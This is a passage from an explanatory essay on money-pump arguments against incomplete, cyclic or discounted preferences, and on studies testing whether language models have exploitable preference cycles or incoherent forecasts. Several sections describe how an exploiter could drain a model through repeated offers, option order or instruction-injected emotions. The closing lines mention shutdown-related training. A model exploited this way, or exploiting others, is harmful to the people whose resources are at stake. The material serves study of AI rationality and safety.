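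Kosonen considers several ways to avoid this money pump. If the mother also ignores a chance of exactly one in a million, her preferences satisfy the standard continuity axiom but break a stronger version, and a seller can still exploit the jump just above the threshold. If she gives less weight to chances slightly above the threshold, she would pay less, but a bigger prize can raise the amount again. Kosonen finds this pump less worrying than the one against agents who violate independence, because the mother at least gets a slightly better chance.

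Probability discounting exposes her to that other pump too. Suppose she values money in proportion to the amount, so she prefers an even chance of $10 million to $1 million for sure. If she will receive her choice only if an event with a probability of 1.5 in a million happens, her chance of the $10 million is only 0.75 in a million, which she ignores. Her chance of the $1 million is still above the threshold and is worth $1.50 to her. If she starts with the chance of $1 million, she will pay $1 to make sure that nobody offers her the gamble instead after the event has happened, because she would then accept it. This time she gets nothing for her dollar, because she could have refused the gamble for free.

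She could avoid the fee by sticking to a plan, but Kosonen shows that this can have terrible results. Suppose there is a two-in-a-million chance that the mother will face a gamble with a 49% chance of disaster and a 51% chance of gaining a dollar. If she doesn't face the gamble, she gains a dollar. The overall chance of disaster is 0.98 in a million, so she ignores it, but the chance of gaining a dollar from the gamble is 1.02 in a million, so she counts it. She therefore plans to turn down any offer to cancel the gamble. If she then faces the gamble and sticks to her plan, she must accept a 49% chance of disaster for a 51% chance of a dollar, however bad the disaster is.

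Kosonen also considers a rule against choosing any plan that the agent could have had for less money. This rule prevents the $1 payment, but a seller can get around it by slightly changing the odds. The mother would then be paying for a plan that is almost, but not exactly, the same as the free one, so the rule wouldn't apply.

An upper limit on utilities avoids these problems because it doesn't require breaking any of the four axioms. If no outcome can be worth more than $10 million to the mother, a mugger with a one-in-a-trillion chance of telling the truth can't get more than a thousandth of a cent from her. But Kosonen shows that if she accepts this limit and also thinks that the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, she will sometimes have to choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

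## What happens when the agent cannot foresee or remember the offers?

Whether the father foresees the offer makes no difference, because a seller can exploit him with just one, but foresight matters a great deal for the job candidate, the student and the contestant. Philosophers usually assume that the victim of a money pump knows every offer in advance, since losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. Gustafsson cites the philosopher R. A. Briggs's suggestion that the exploiter may know more than the agent, as long as the exploiter behaves as the agent expects.

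Thornley uses the same assumption to defend agents with incomplete preferences. He argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that if an agent doesn't know what offers are coming, we can blame its losses on ignorance instead of its preferences. This may show that the agent isn't irrational, but the agent still loses money.

### Surprise blocks some pumps and revives others

| Scheme | If the agent knows every offer in advance | If each offer comes as a surprise |
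| --- | --- | --- |
| The dean's original three trades | The candidate trades once and stops at a contract he prefers | He pays for all three trades and ends up where he started |
| Upfront Money Pump | He pays the dean to make no more offers | He pays nothing and ends up with C, which he prefers to A |
| Precaution Money Pump | The student pays $100 at once if she follows the precautionary rule | She refuses to pay, but may later turn down free music and then accept music minus $100 |
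| Independence Money Pump | The contestant pays up to $9,900 to end the offers | She pays nothing in advance and accepts the swap if the host offers it |

The last three schemes, designed for agents with foresight, work only if the victim predicts a later offer and pays to avoid its consequences. The exploiter therefore has to announce his offers and make the victim believe him, because someone who expects no further offers has no reason to pay to end them.

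Cyclic preferences become much more dangerous, though. Foresight protected the candidate from the dean's original scheme, and without it he loses $60 per lap until his preferences change or he refuses to trade. The contestant isn't safe either, because the host can now charge her both before and after the draw, using the scheme that works on a myopic contestant.

Thornley now has doubts about assuming foreknowledge because of a milder violation of transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, it happens to take C. It then pays a cent to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A, so it has paid two cents for something it could have had for free. An agent that knew about the upgrades would see that choosing C leads to A minus two cents, and would choose A.

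Thornley gave this answer himself, but added that he had become less convinced that advanced artificial agents will know their trades in advance. If they won't, the money pump works, and "maybe" we have some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive, though he thought other considerations count against expecting this. He kept his claim about completeness, because an agent can have gaps in its preferences without violating transitivity in this way.

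### Offers the agent suspects and offers it never imagined

Wentworth objects that an agent that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley replies that the agent can treat possible offers as part of a gamble. Suppose the student has a place in medicine and can swap it for music. She thinks there is a 50% chance that music students will later be offered medicine plus $100, and a 50% chance that she would accept if offered. Swapping therefore gives her a 25% chance of medicine plus $100 and a 75% chance of music.

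If she is torn between valuing music at $10,000 more than medicine and at $10,000 less, the swap is worth either $7,525 or −$7,475 to her. She can't rank the swap against staying in medicine, so she may stay. If the better offer then goes to the music students, she has missed out on $100, but she didn't choose a gamble she liked less than another.

One critic thinks staying is a mistake, because if she swapped and then accepted any better offer, she would always end up with something better than plain medicine or something she couldn't rank against it. Thornley answers that ranking gambles this way leads to cyclic preferences, as Francis and Gustafsson's three-box example also shows.

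A designer may know which offers are common even if the agent doesn't. Suppose that in 60% of cases only agents that pick music get a chance at medicine plus $100, and in the other 40% only agents that pick medicine get a chance at music plus $100. Half the time, an agent that tosses a coin ends up with a career without the $100 when it could have had the same career with it. An agent designed to always pick music ends up this way only 40% of the time. But Thornley points out that if the two cases are equally common, no fixed choice does better than the coin.

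An agent can't assign a probability to an offer it has never imagined. In one case from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an agent chooses A over B because it thinks both are final, and then discovers that B would have led to A+. Petersen blames the agent's ignorance, since an agent that was indifferent between A and B could make the same choice and regret it just as much.

Sticking to a plan doesn't help much here. The contestant can resolve to refuse the gamble she knows about, but if the host surprises her with a different one, she has no plan for it. Petersen's extended rule excludes anything worse than an option the agent knew it could have had. This covers surprises, but only if the agent remembers its earlier options.

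### A student with a notebook

Two students each have a place in medicine and the same preferential gap between medicine and music. A swindler offers each of them music in exchange for medicine, without warning that he will then offer medicine minus $100 in exchange for music. Each student tosses a coin to decide on the first swap. One writes down every option she gives up or turns down, and refuses anything worse than an option on her list. The other decides on each offer without considering earlier options, so she tosses the coin again for the second swap.

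If the student with the notebook swaps, she writes "medicine, no fee" and refuses to pay $100 to return. She ends up with medicine or music and loses no money. The forgetful student has a one in four chance of losing $100.

The difference grows if the swindler makes more offers. Suppose he makes 40. Whenever a student is in medicine, he offers her music for free, and whenever she is in music, he offers her medicine for another $100. The forgetful student accepts 20 offers on average, and every second one she accepts costs her $100. If her gap persists as her losses grow, she loses $975 on average, while the student with the notebook still loses nothing.

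Her rule never requires her to refuse something she prefers to what she has, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can always keep what she has. Suppose the rule did exclude an offer she preferred. The offer would have to be worse than some option in her notebook. By transitivity, what she has would also be worse than that option, but her rule never lets her hold anything worse than an option in the notebook. Thornley's version of this argument assumes that she can foresee the offers, but this assumption is unnecessary for swaps she is free to refuse.

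She does need foresight if she might lose what she has. Suppose she moves to music, the music school closes, and she must choose between medicine minus $100 and medicine minus $200. Her rule excludes both, so the best she can do is take medicine minus $100. If she had foreseen the closure, she would have stayed in medicine.

The notebook would also protect the candidate with cyclic preferences, but he would have to act against them. After he pays $20 to swap A for C, the dean offers him B. His notebook rules out B because he gave up A, which he prefers to B. But he also prefers B to C, so he will be tempted to ignore the notebook.

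A notebook won't contain a better offer that the student would have received only after a swap she refused. It also doesn't protect her from a seller who lies about what she is getting. If she can combine offers, as Sally can with her two bets, she has to check combinations of past options as well as single ones.

### How much does the agent have to remember?

The student doesn't have to keep every entry. If she has turned down free medicine, she can cross out medicine minus $100, because anything worse than medicine minus $100 is also worse than free medicine. As long as her offers are all versions of medicine or music at different prices, she needs only two entries, one for the best version of each that she has turned down. More generally, if her options fall into the classes Petersen describes, where two options are comparable exactly when they share a class, she needs at most one entry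 per class.

Other preferences require a longer notebook. Suppose she ranks one job above another only if it has both better pay and more room for creativity. If she turns down 100 jobs, each slightly better paid and slightly less creative than the last, she can't cross out any of them. To be sure that a new job is acceptable, she has to compare it with all 100.

Each entry must also record every feature of the offer that she cares about, or she may not notice that a new offer is a worse version of an old one. Crossing out entries is safe only while her preferences stay the same. If she later starts to care about living near her family, a badly paid job that she crossed out may have been the best one she refused.

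An agent can follow the cautious default without remembering past offers or foreseeing future ones. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents can violate completeness or transitivity and still avoid harm by keeping what they have unless someone offers them something unambiguously better. Every swap they make is then an improvement, so they can't end up with something worse than what they started with.

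Mandler also points out that if we define preferences by choices, a harmless series of choices can be intransitive. For example, a student who follows the default will keep medicine when someone offers her music. If she starts in music, she will keep it when someone offers her medicine plus $100. She will also gladly swap medicine for medicine plus $100. Her choices seem to form a cycle, but nobody can use it to take her money.

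People may already follow a policy like this. They often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and economists usually explain this endowment effect by saying that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Choices without preferences* argues that a conservative way of acting on incomplete preferences explains it better. The other policy it discusses, making an arbitrary choice and then staying consistent with it, does require memory. Someone who arbitrarily picks music over medicine and then dance over music must remember both choices to avoid picking medicine over dance, which would complete a cycle.

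### Do money pumps assume an agent without memory?

Some readers object that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory. They see no reason for a candidate who remembers that he once had A for free to pay to get it back. This is an objection to decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.

An agent can satisfy separability without forgetting anything. The candidate may remember A but treat it as irrelevant to the current choice. An agent that only wants to keep its money can still use its notebook.

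An agent can also use its memory as evidence, which separability allows. Gustafsson accepts that an agent's past choices may matter if they help it predict its future ones, and the same goes for an exploiter's past offers. Using memory this way adds nothing when the agent already knows the whole decision tree, as in his examples, but it may be the agent's best way to regain some foresight when offers come as a surprise.

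Suppose the dean has taken the candidate around the cycle once, for $60, and the candidate now expects one more round of offers. He can reason backward from the last offer, so he pays $20 for C and then stops. He has paid $80 in total, but he has a contract he prefers to the one he started with.

### What the exploiter needs to know, and what he risks

The dean has to know the direction of the candidate's cycle and how much the candidate will pay for each trade. He also has to expect the candidate to keep trading. If the candidate stops after the first trade, the dean has earned $20 by replacing a $5,000 contract with a $6,000 one. If the dean paid the salary himself, he would be $980 worse off in the first year.

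Some pumps expose the exploiter to this risk even if the victim always pays. In what Gustafsson calls the Three-Way Money Pump, the candidate first picks one of three pairs of contracts, and then one contract from that pair:

- A for a fee, or B for free
- B for a fee, or C for free
- C for a fee, or A for free

If the fees are small enough, the candidate prefers the contract with the fee in every pair, so he pays for a contract that another pair offers for free. But the dean can't predict which pair the candidate will pick, and may have to give him B or C in exchange for A. The candidate may then have paid for a contract he didn't have before, which looks less irrational and is less profitable for the dean.

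Preferential gaps make exploitation even harder. The swindler may end up with the student's place in medicine instead of her money. He also has to guess how wide her gap is, because if a $100 fee is enough to make her prefer music, she will never pay it to return to medicine.

The swindler avoids most of this risk if the student is forgetful. If she tosses a coin again each time, he can repeat his second offer until she accepts, and the chance that she refuses ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. If she keeps a record in a notebook, he will never get his place in music back on those terms, however often he repeats the offer.

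The student could also refuse to deal with the swindler again once she realizes what he is doing. This limits her loss and still lets her make good trades with other people. But the swindler may come back under another name, and she can lose money without meeting a swindler. One person might give her a place in music for her place in medicine, and another, who knows nothing about the first, might sell her a place in medicine for $100. Her notebook works no matter who makes the offers.

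Learning from losses doesn't help if the first loss is ruinous. In the extended version of the Upfront Money Pump, the dean takes more than $1 million in a single payment. But he can do this only if the candidate knows about more than 100 million later offers and believes that the dean would make them. Making that many offers at one per second would take over three years, so the candidate could reasonably doubt that the dean would make them all, and refuse to pay.

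## Do language models have preference cycles that can be exploited?

A language model would be a more practical target for the dean than the job candidate, because he could make it offers at any speed. Like the forgetful student, it also starts each new conversation without information from earlier ones, unless someone stores a record.

Experiments have found cycles in language models' answers, but these cycles don't show that anyone could take a model's money. A model may choose A over B, B over C and C over A only because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. A cycle is better evidence of cyclic preferences if it persists when researchers repeat each question many times and swap the order of the options. Even then, the model loses money only if it will pay to trade around the cycle.

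### How random answers imitate a cycle

Language models usually pick each word at random, using probabilities they have calculated, so the same question can get different answers. If a model chooses between each pair of options with equal probability, its answers about A, B and C have eight equally likely combinations. Two of these are cycles, so the model will seem to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time. A model that ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, will produce a cycle 9% of the time. In general, an error rate of e produces cycles at a rate of e(1 − e).

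*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four small models on film recommendations and found that they violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases. Error rates of about 5% to 15% could produce similar figures even if the models had no stable preference cycles.

Statistical tests therefore look at how often a model picks each option. Let P(A,B) be the probability that it picks A over B. Researchers use three conditions:

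- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least ½, then so is P(A,C).
- **The mixture model:** the model behaves as if it drew a complete ranking at random before each answer. With up to five options, this requires P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1 for any three of them.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least ½, then P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

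| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Mixture | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | passes | passes | passes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | passes | fails | fails |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | passes | fails |

Only the last row contains a cycle in the model's most frequent answers. A model can therefore fail the mixture test or the strong test without having a cycle, and it can pass the mixture test even if it has one.

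### Do the cycles survive repetition?

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested whether the choices of ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models met the weak and mixture conditions. The models chose between gambles such as a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 and an 8-in-24 chance of $4.75. The experiment collected 60,000 choices across five sets of gambles, six ways of writing them, both orders and ten random seeds.

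For each model, set and format, Song and colleagues compared both conditions with an alternative that allows cycles. In 11 of these 600 comparisons, the data favored the alternative by more than about three to one. Ten of the 11 were evidence against the mixture model. The other was evidence against weak stochastic transitivity, and was the only sign of a cycle in a model's most frequent answers. All 11 came from versions trained further for conversation or for following instructions, and seven came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

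Passing these tests doesn't show that a model has sensible preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would be recorded as choosing each gamble 50% of the time and would satisfy the mixture model.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives clearer evidence of cycles. Each model chose between portfolios described by their expected return and risk, and answered in one word without reasoning first. Before a language model picks a word, it gives every candidate a score. Buchanan and Foster read these scores from seven open models, which removes the effect of random sampling. For five proprietary models, they estimated the probability of each answer, mostly from repeated answers.

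Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options, then looked at chains in which a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third. Four of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, preferred the first to the third in every chain. Qwen 3 8B failed to do so in about 4% of chains, and Claude 4.5 Haiku in about 14%. Since Qwen's scores came straight from the model, sampling error can't explain its cycles. But this measure counts weak and strong preferences equally, and a model that barely prefers one portfolio to another may not pay anything to swap.

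In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders. In nearly every case, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single ranking with independent random errors could produce. The violations remained even with the wording and order held fixed.

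Some violations like this were cycles, though they needn't be. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws each answer from one of them. Assuming several rankings often predicted new answers better than assuming a single one. Their estimates ranged from one effective ranking to almost five, compared with about 2.6 for people's answers to the car dilemmas. However, this explanation doesn't cover Gemma 3 12B's answers about jokes, which also failed the test even though the researchers found only one ranking in them.

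If the explanation is right, such a model is like the married couple with the red car. Each of its rankings is consistent, but a dealer can still profit because the model alternates between them.

### Choices that depend on the menu

A swindler may not need a preference cycle if he can influence a model by changing how he presents the options. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio under two labels, nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. A model loses nothing by this when the portfolios are identical. But if it were nearly indifferent between two different portfolios and favored whichever came first, a swindler could list the one it didn't have first, charge a small fee to switch, and then do the same to switch it back. Researchers average over both orders to find a model's underlying preferences, but the swindler would use the order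 that suited him. The model's bias would still have to be strong enough to outweigh the fee.

The models also reacted to irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, and measured how much it changed the odds of choosing one of the original pair over the other. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is 2/(1 + k). Average scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, a fifteenfold change, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, a change of less than a fifth. Even a large change in the odds affects the choice only if the two portfolios were already close. After the correction for order, however, all 12 models always favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.

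Emotional language can have a larger effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told the reasoning model Qwen3 4B to pretend to feel various emotions. When pretending to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure amount. When pretending to be angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less. Within the range they tested, the model would trade a gamble worth $57.50 on average for a sure $50 while pretending to be afraid, and might trade the $50 for a gamble worth $42.50 while pretending to be angry. Someone who could write part of the model's instructions might therefore profit by changing its preferences between trades.

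### Reasoning, size and the other axioms

Tak and colleagues also tested models on all four expected-utility axioms:

- For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and required the same answer.
- For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three. In one set, the options were telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and letting someone die, and telling a truth that leads to a death.
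- For continuity, they compared a sure $20 with a gamble on $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched between the two only once.
- For independence, they mixed two options with the same third lottery and checked whether the preference reversed.

They compared the models on each axiom and overall, and found that models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more consistently. They conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

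Some of these tests are weak evidence about a model's own preferences. The continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, so a model that would otherwise make Allais's choices could still pass by doing the arithmetic. The completeness test also can't identify a preferential gap, because the student would pass if she always said "medicine" when forced to choose.

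Qwen3 4B followed expected value closely when the odds were known, even without being told to maximize money. But it strongly preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to one with an unknown mixture. This result doesn't show that Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, which targets people who dislike ambiguity, would work on the model. Both urns paid the same prize, and only for a red ball, so the model might have used the known odds just to break a tie, or assumed that the other urn held fewer red balls.

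Larger models may have more coherent preferences. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected-utility axioms. He adds that stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence, so the strength of the earlier result is disputed. Mazeika and colleagues fitted one utility score to each option and treated the remaining variation as noise. These scores can fit most of a model's answers and still miss a few real cycles, and someone trying to exploit the model needs only one.

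In Buchanan and Foster's results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the larger model in each family had fewer preference cycles than the smaller one, but adding an irrelevant third portfolio affected its choices more.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that these problems are built into language models. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then either outputs the most likely word or picks one at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein assumes that an ideal model's probabilities are consistent across questions, as if they came from one set of beliefs. He also assumes that the model stays uncertain because it learns from texts that give different answers, so its probability is spread over several rankings of A, B and C.

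The left-hand column below is his example. The right-hand column shows another way to spread the probability.

| | Goldstein's example | Another model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B, then C | 40% | 33% |
| A, then C, then B | 0% | 17% |
| B, then A, then C | 0% | 25% |
| B, then C, then A | 20% | 8% |
| C, then A, then B | 20% | 10% |
| C, then B, then A | 20% | 7% |
| **Picks A over B** | **60%** | **60%** |
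| **Picks B over C** | **60%** | **67%** |
| **Picks C over A** | **60%** | **25%** |

If Goldstein's model always gives its most likely answer, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. He infers that it would also pay a small price for each swap, and so lose money.

The example shows that a next-word predictor can have a cycle, but not that it must. The model on the right gives A, B and C weights of 3, 2 and 1, and chooses between any two in proportion to their weights. It spreads the probability over all six rankings, and none gets more than a third. Its most likely answers still rank A above B, B above C and A above C, so it has no cycle. This is a counterexample to Goldstein's claim that a cycle is guaranteed once the probability is spread over enough rankings.

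The weights in this example always give the more valuable option the higher probability, contrary to Goldstein's deeper claim that "probability cannot be forced into the shape of expected value". Buchanan and Foster prove that the standard way of turning a model's scores into probabilities also does this when the scores measure utility. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Developers can therefore train a next-word predictor to choose according to a utility function, at least within a narrow set of problems.

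Goldstein's second argument is about models that pick their answers at random. Such a model can contradict itself if it gives two different rankings some probability. This is true of individual answers, but it is also true of anyone who sometimes makes mistakes, and an operator can reduce the problem by always taking the most likely answer.

Goldstein accepts that a model may avoid exploitation within a single conversation, because it can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. He compares this to resolute choice. He also suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI, and that keeping conversations short could therefore make AI safer. But an AI that saved its refused offers in a file would have the same protection as the student with the notebook.

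### From cyclic answers to lost money

None of the results above measures how much money a model lost in a series of trades. Andrews says that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed how to build money pumps from models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities, and how to correct the models' answers afterwards. He doesn't say how much money these schemes extracted. A money pump built from stated preferences shows what a model would lose if it traded according to its answers, but the model might behave differently if it had to pay.

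If a model does trade as it answers, even random mistakes can be expensive. Suppose the dean makes each offer in a new conversation and repeats it until the model accepts. A model with Goldstein's cycle accepts each offer 60% of the time, so the dean needs five offers on average to take it around the cycle and collect three fees. The model that ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, can be taken around the same cycle. Starting from A, it needs ten offers on average to accept C, then slightly more than one each to accept B and A. The dean collects the same three fees after about 12 offers.

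Even if a statistical test attributes a model's cycles to noise, the model may still be exploitable. The risk depends on how often it still makes mistakes when they cost money, and on whether it has a record of earlier trades. To measure this, researchers would have to give a model a budget, charge it for each trade and count what was left. They would also need to make the same offers in one conversation and in separate ones, and compare the losses with those of a model that shows no cycle.

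The nearest figure comes from a shopping experiment, cited by Andrews, in which Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. GPT-3.5's cost-efficiency index averaged more than 0.997, which is usually interpreted to mean that its inconsistencies wasted less than 0.3% of its spending. People did worse in similar experiments. But choices between two goods leave less room for inconsistency than choices among many.

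*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) studies incoherent forecasts, which could cost a model money even if its preferences were consistent. In an example from Goldstein, applied here to the horse race, a model considers three sets of odds.

| Chance that these odds are right | Ajax wins | Bella wins | Ajax or Bella wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
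| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model gives its most likely answer to each question, its odds are 30% for Ajax, 40% for Bella and 30% for "Ajax or Bella", because the last figure appears in two of the three sets. On $100 bets at these odds, it pays $70 for the two separate bets and receives $30 for selling the combined one. It owes any $100 it wins on a separate bet to the buyer of the combined one, so it loses $40 whoever wins the race. The weighted averages of the same odds are 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. An operator could approximate them by asking the model each question many times and averaging its answers.

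Reasoning may not be enough to make a model consistent. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) found that even models that reasoned at length made substantially inconsistent forecasts, and that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

### Training against violations

Andrews proposes training models to be more coherent by penalizing violations directly. Developers would generate artificial problems, record a model's answers and calculate a penalty. They wouldn't need to know the correct answers, because each penalty is designed to be zero when some set of beliefs or goals explains everything the model chose:

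- For forecasts, the penalty is the guaranteed profit of the best Dutch book per dollar staked.
- For purchases, it is one minus the cost-efficiency index.
- For investments that pay different amounts in different circumstances, it measures how far the choices are from fitting a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

The cost-efficiency index can miss violations that depend on an exact tie in cost. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random prevents this, because the chance of such a tie is then zero. He also proposes describing the same problem in several ways and counting conflicting answers from the model as a violation. A second model could search for problems that expose further violations.

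Andrews describes the method but doesn't train a model. He cites related work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained models on the outcomes of forecasts and found that this reduced inconsistencies, even though the training didn't target them.

A penalty of zero applies only to the answers tested, so a swindler could still look for a cycle in other choices. A model with no penalty may also be useless. For example, a model that always divided its budget equally between two goods, whatever its user wanted, would receive no penalty for its purchases. Andrews accepts that coherence doesn't show whether a model's goals are good, and would use the penalties alongside other kinds of training.

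The penalties could also remove inconsistencies that a designer wants. Thornley's method, for example, rewards a model for choosing randomly between early and late shutdown. If developers penalized that randomness, they would train the model to settle on a single shutdown time.
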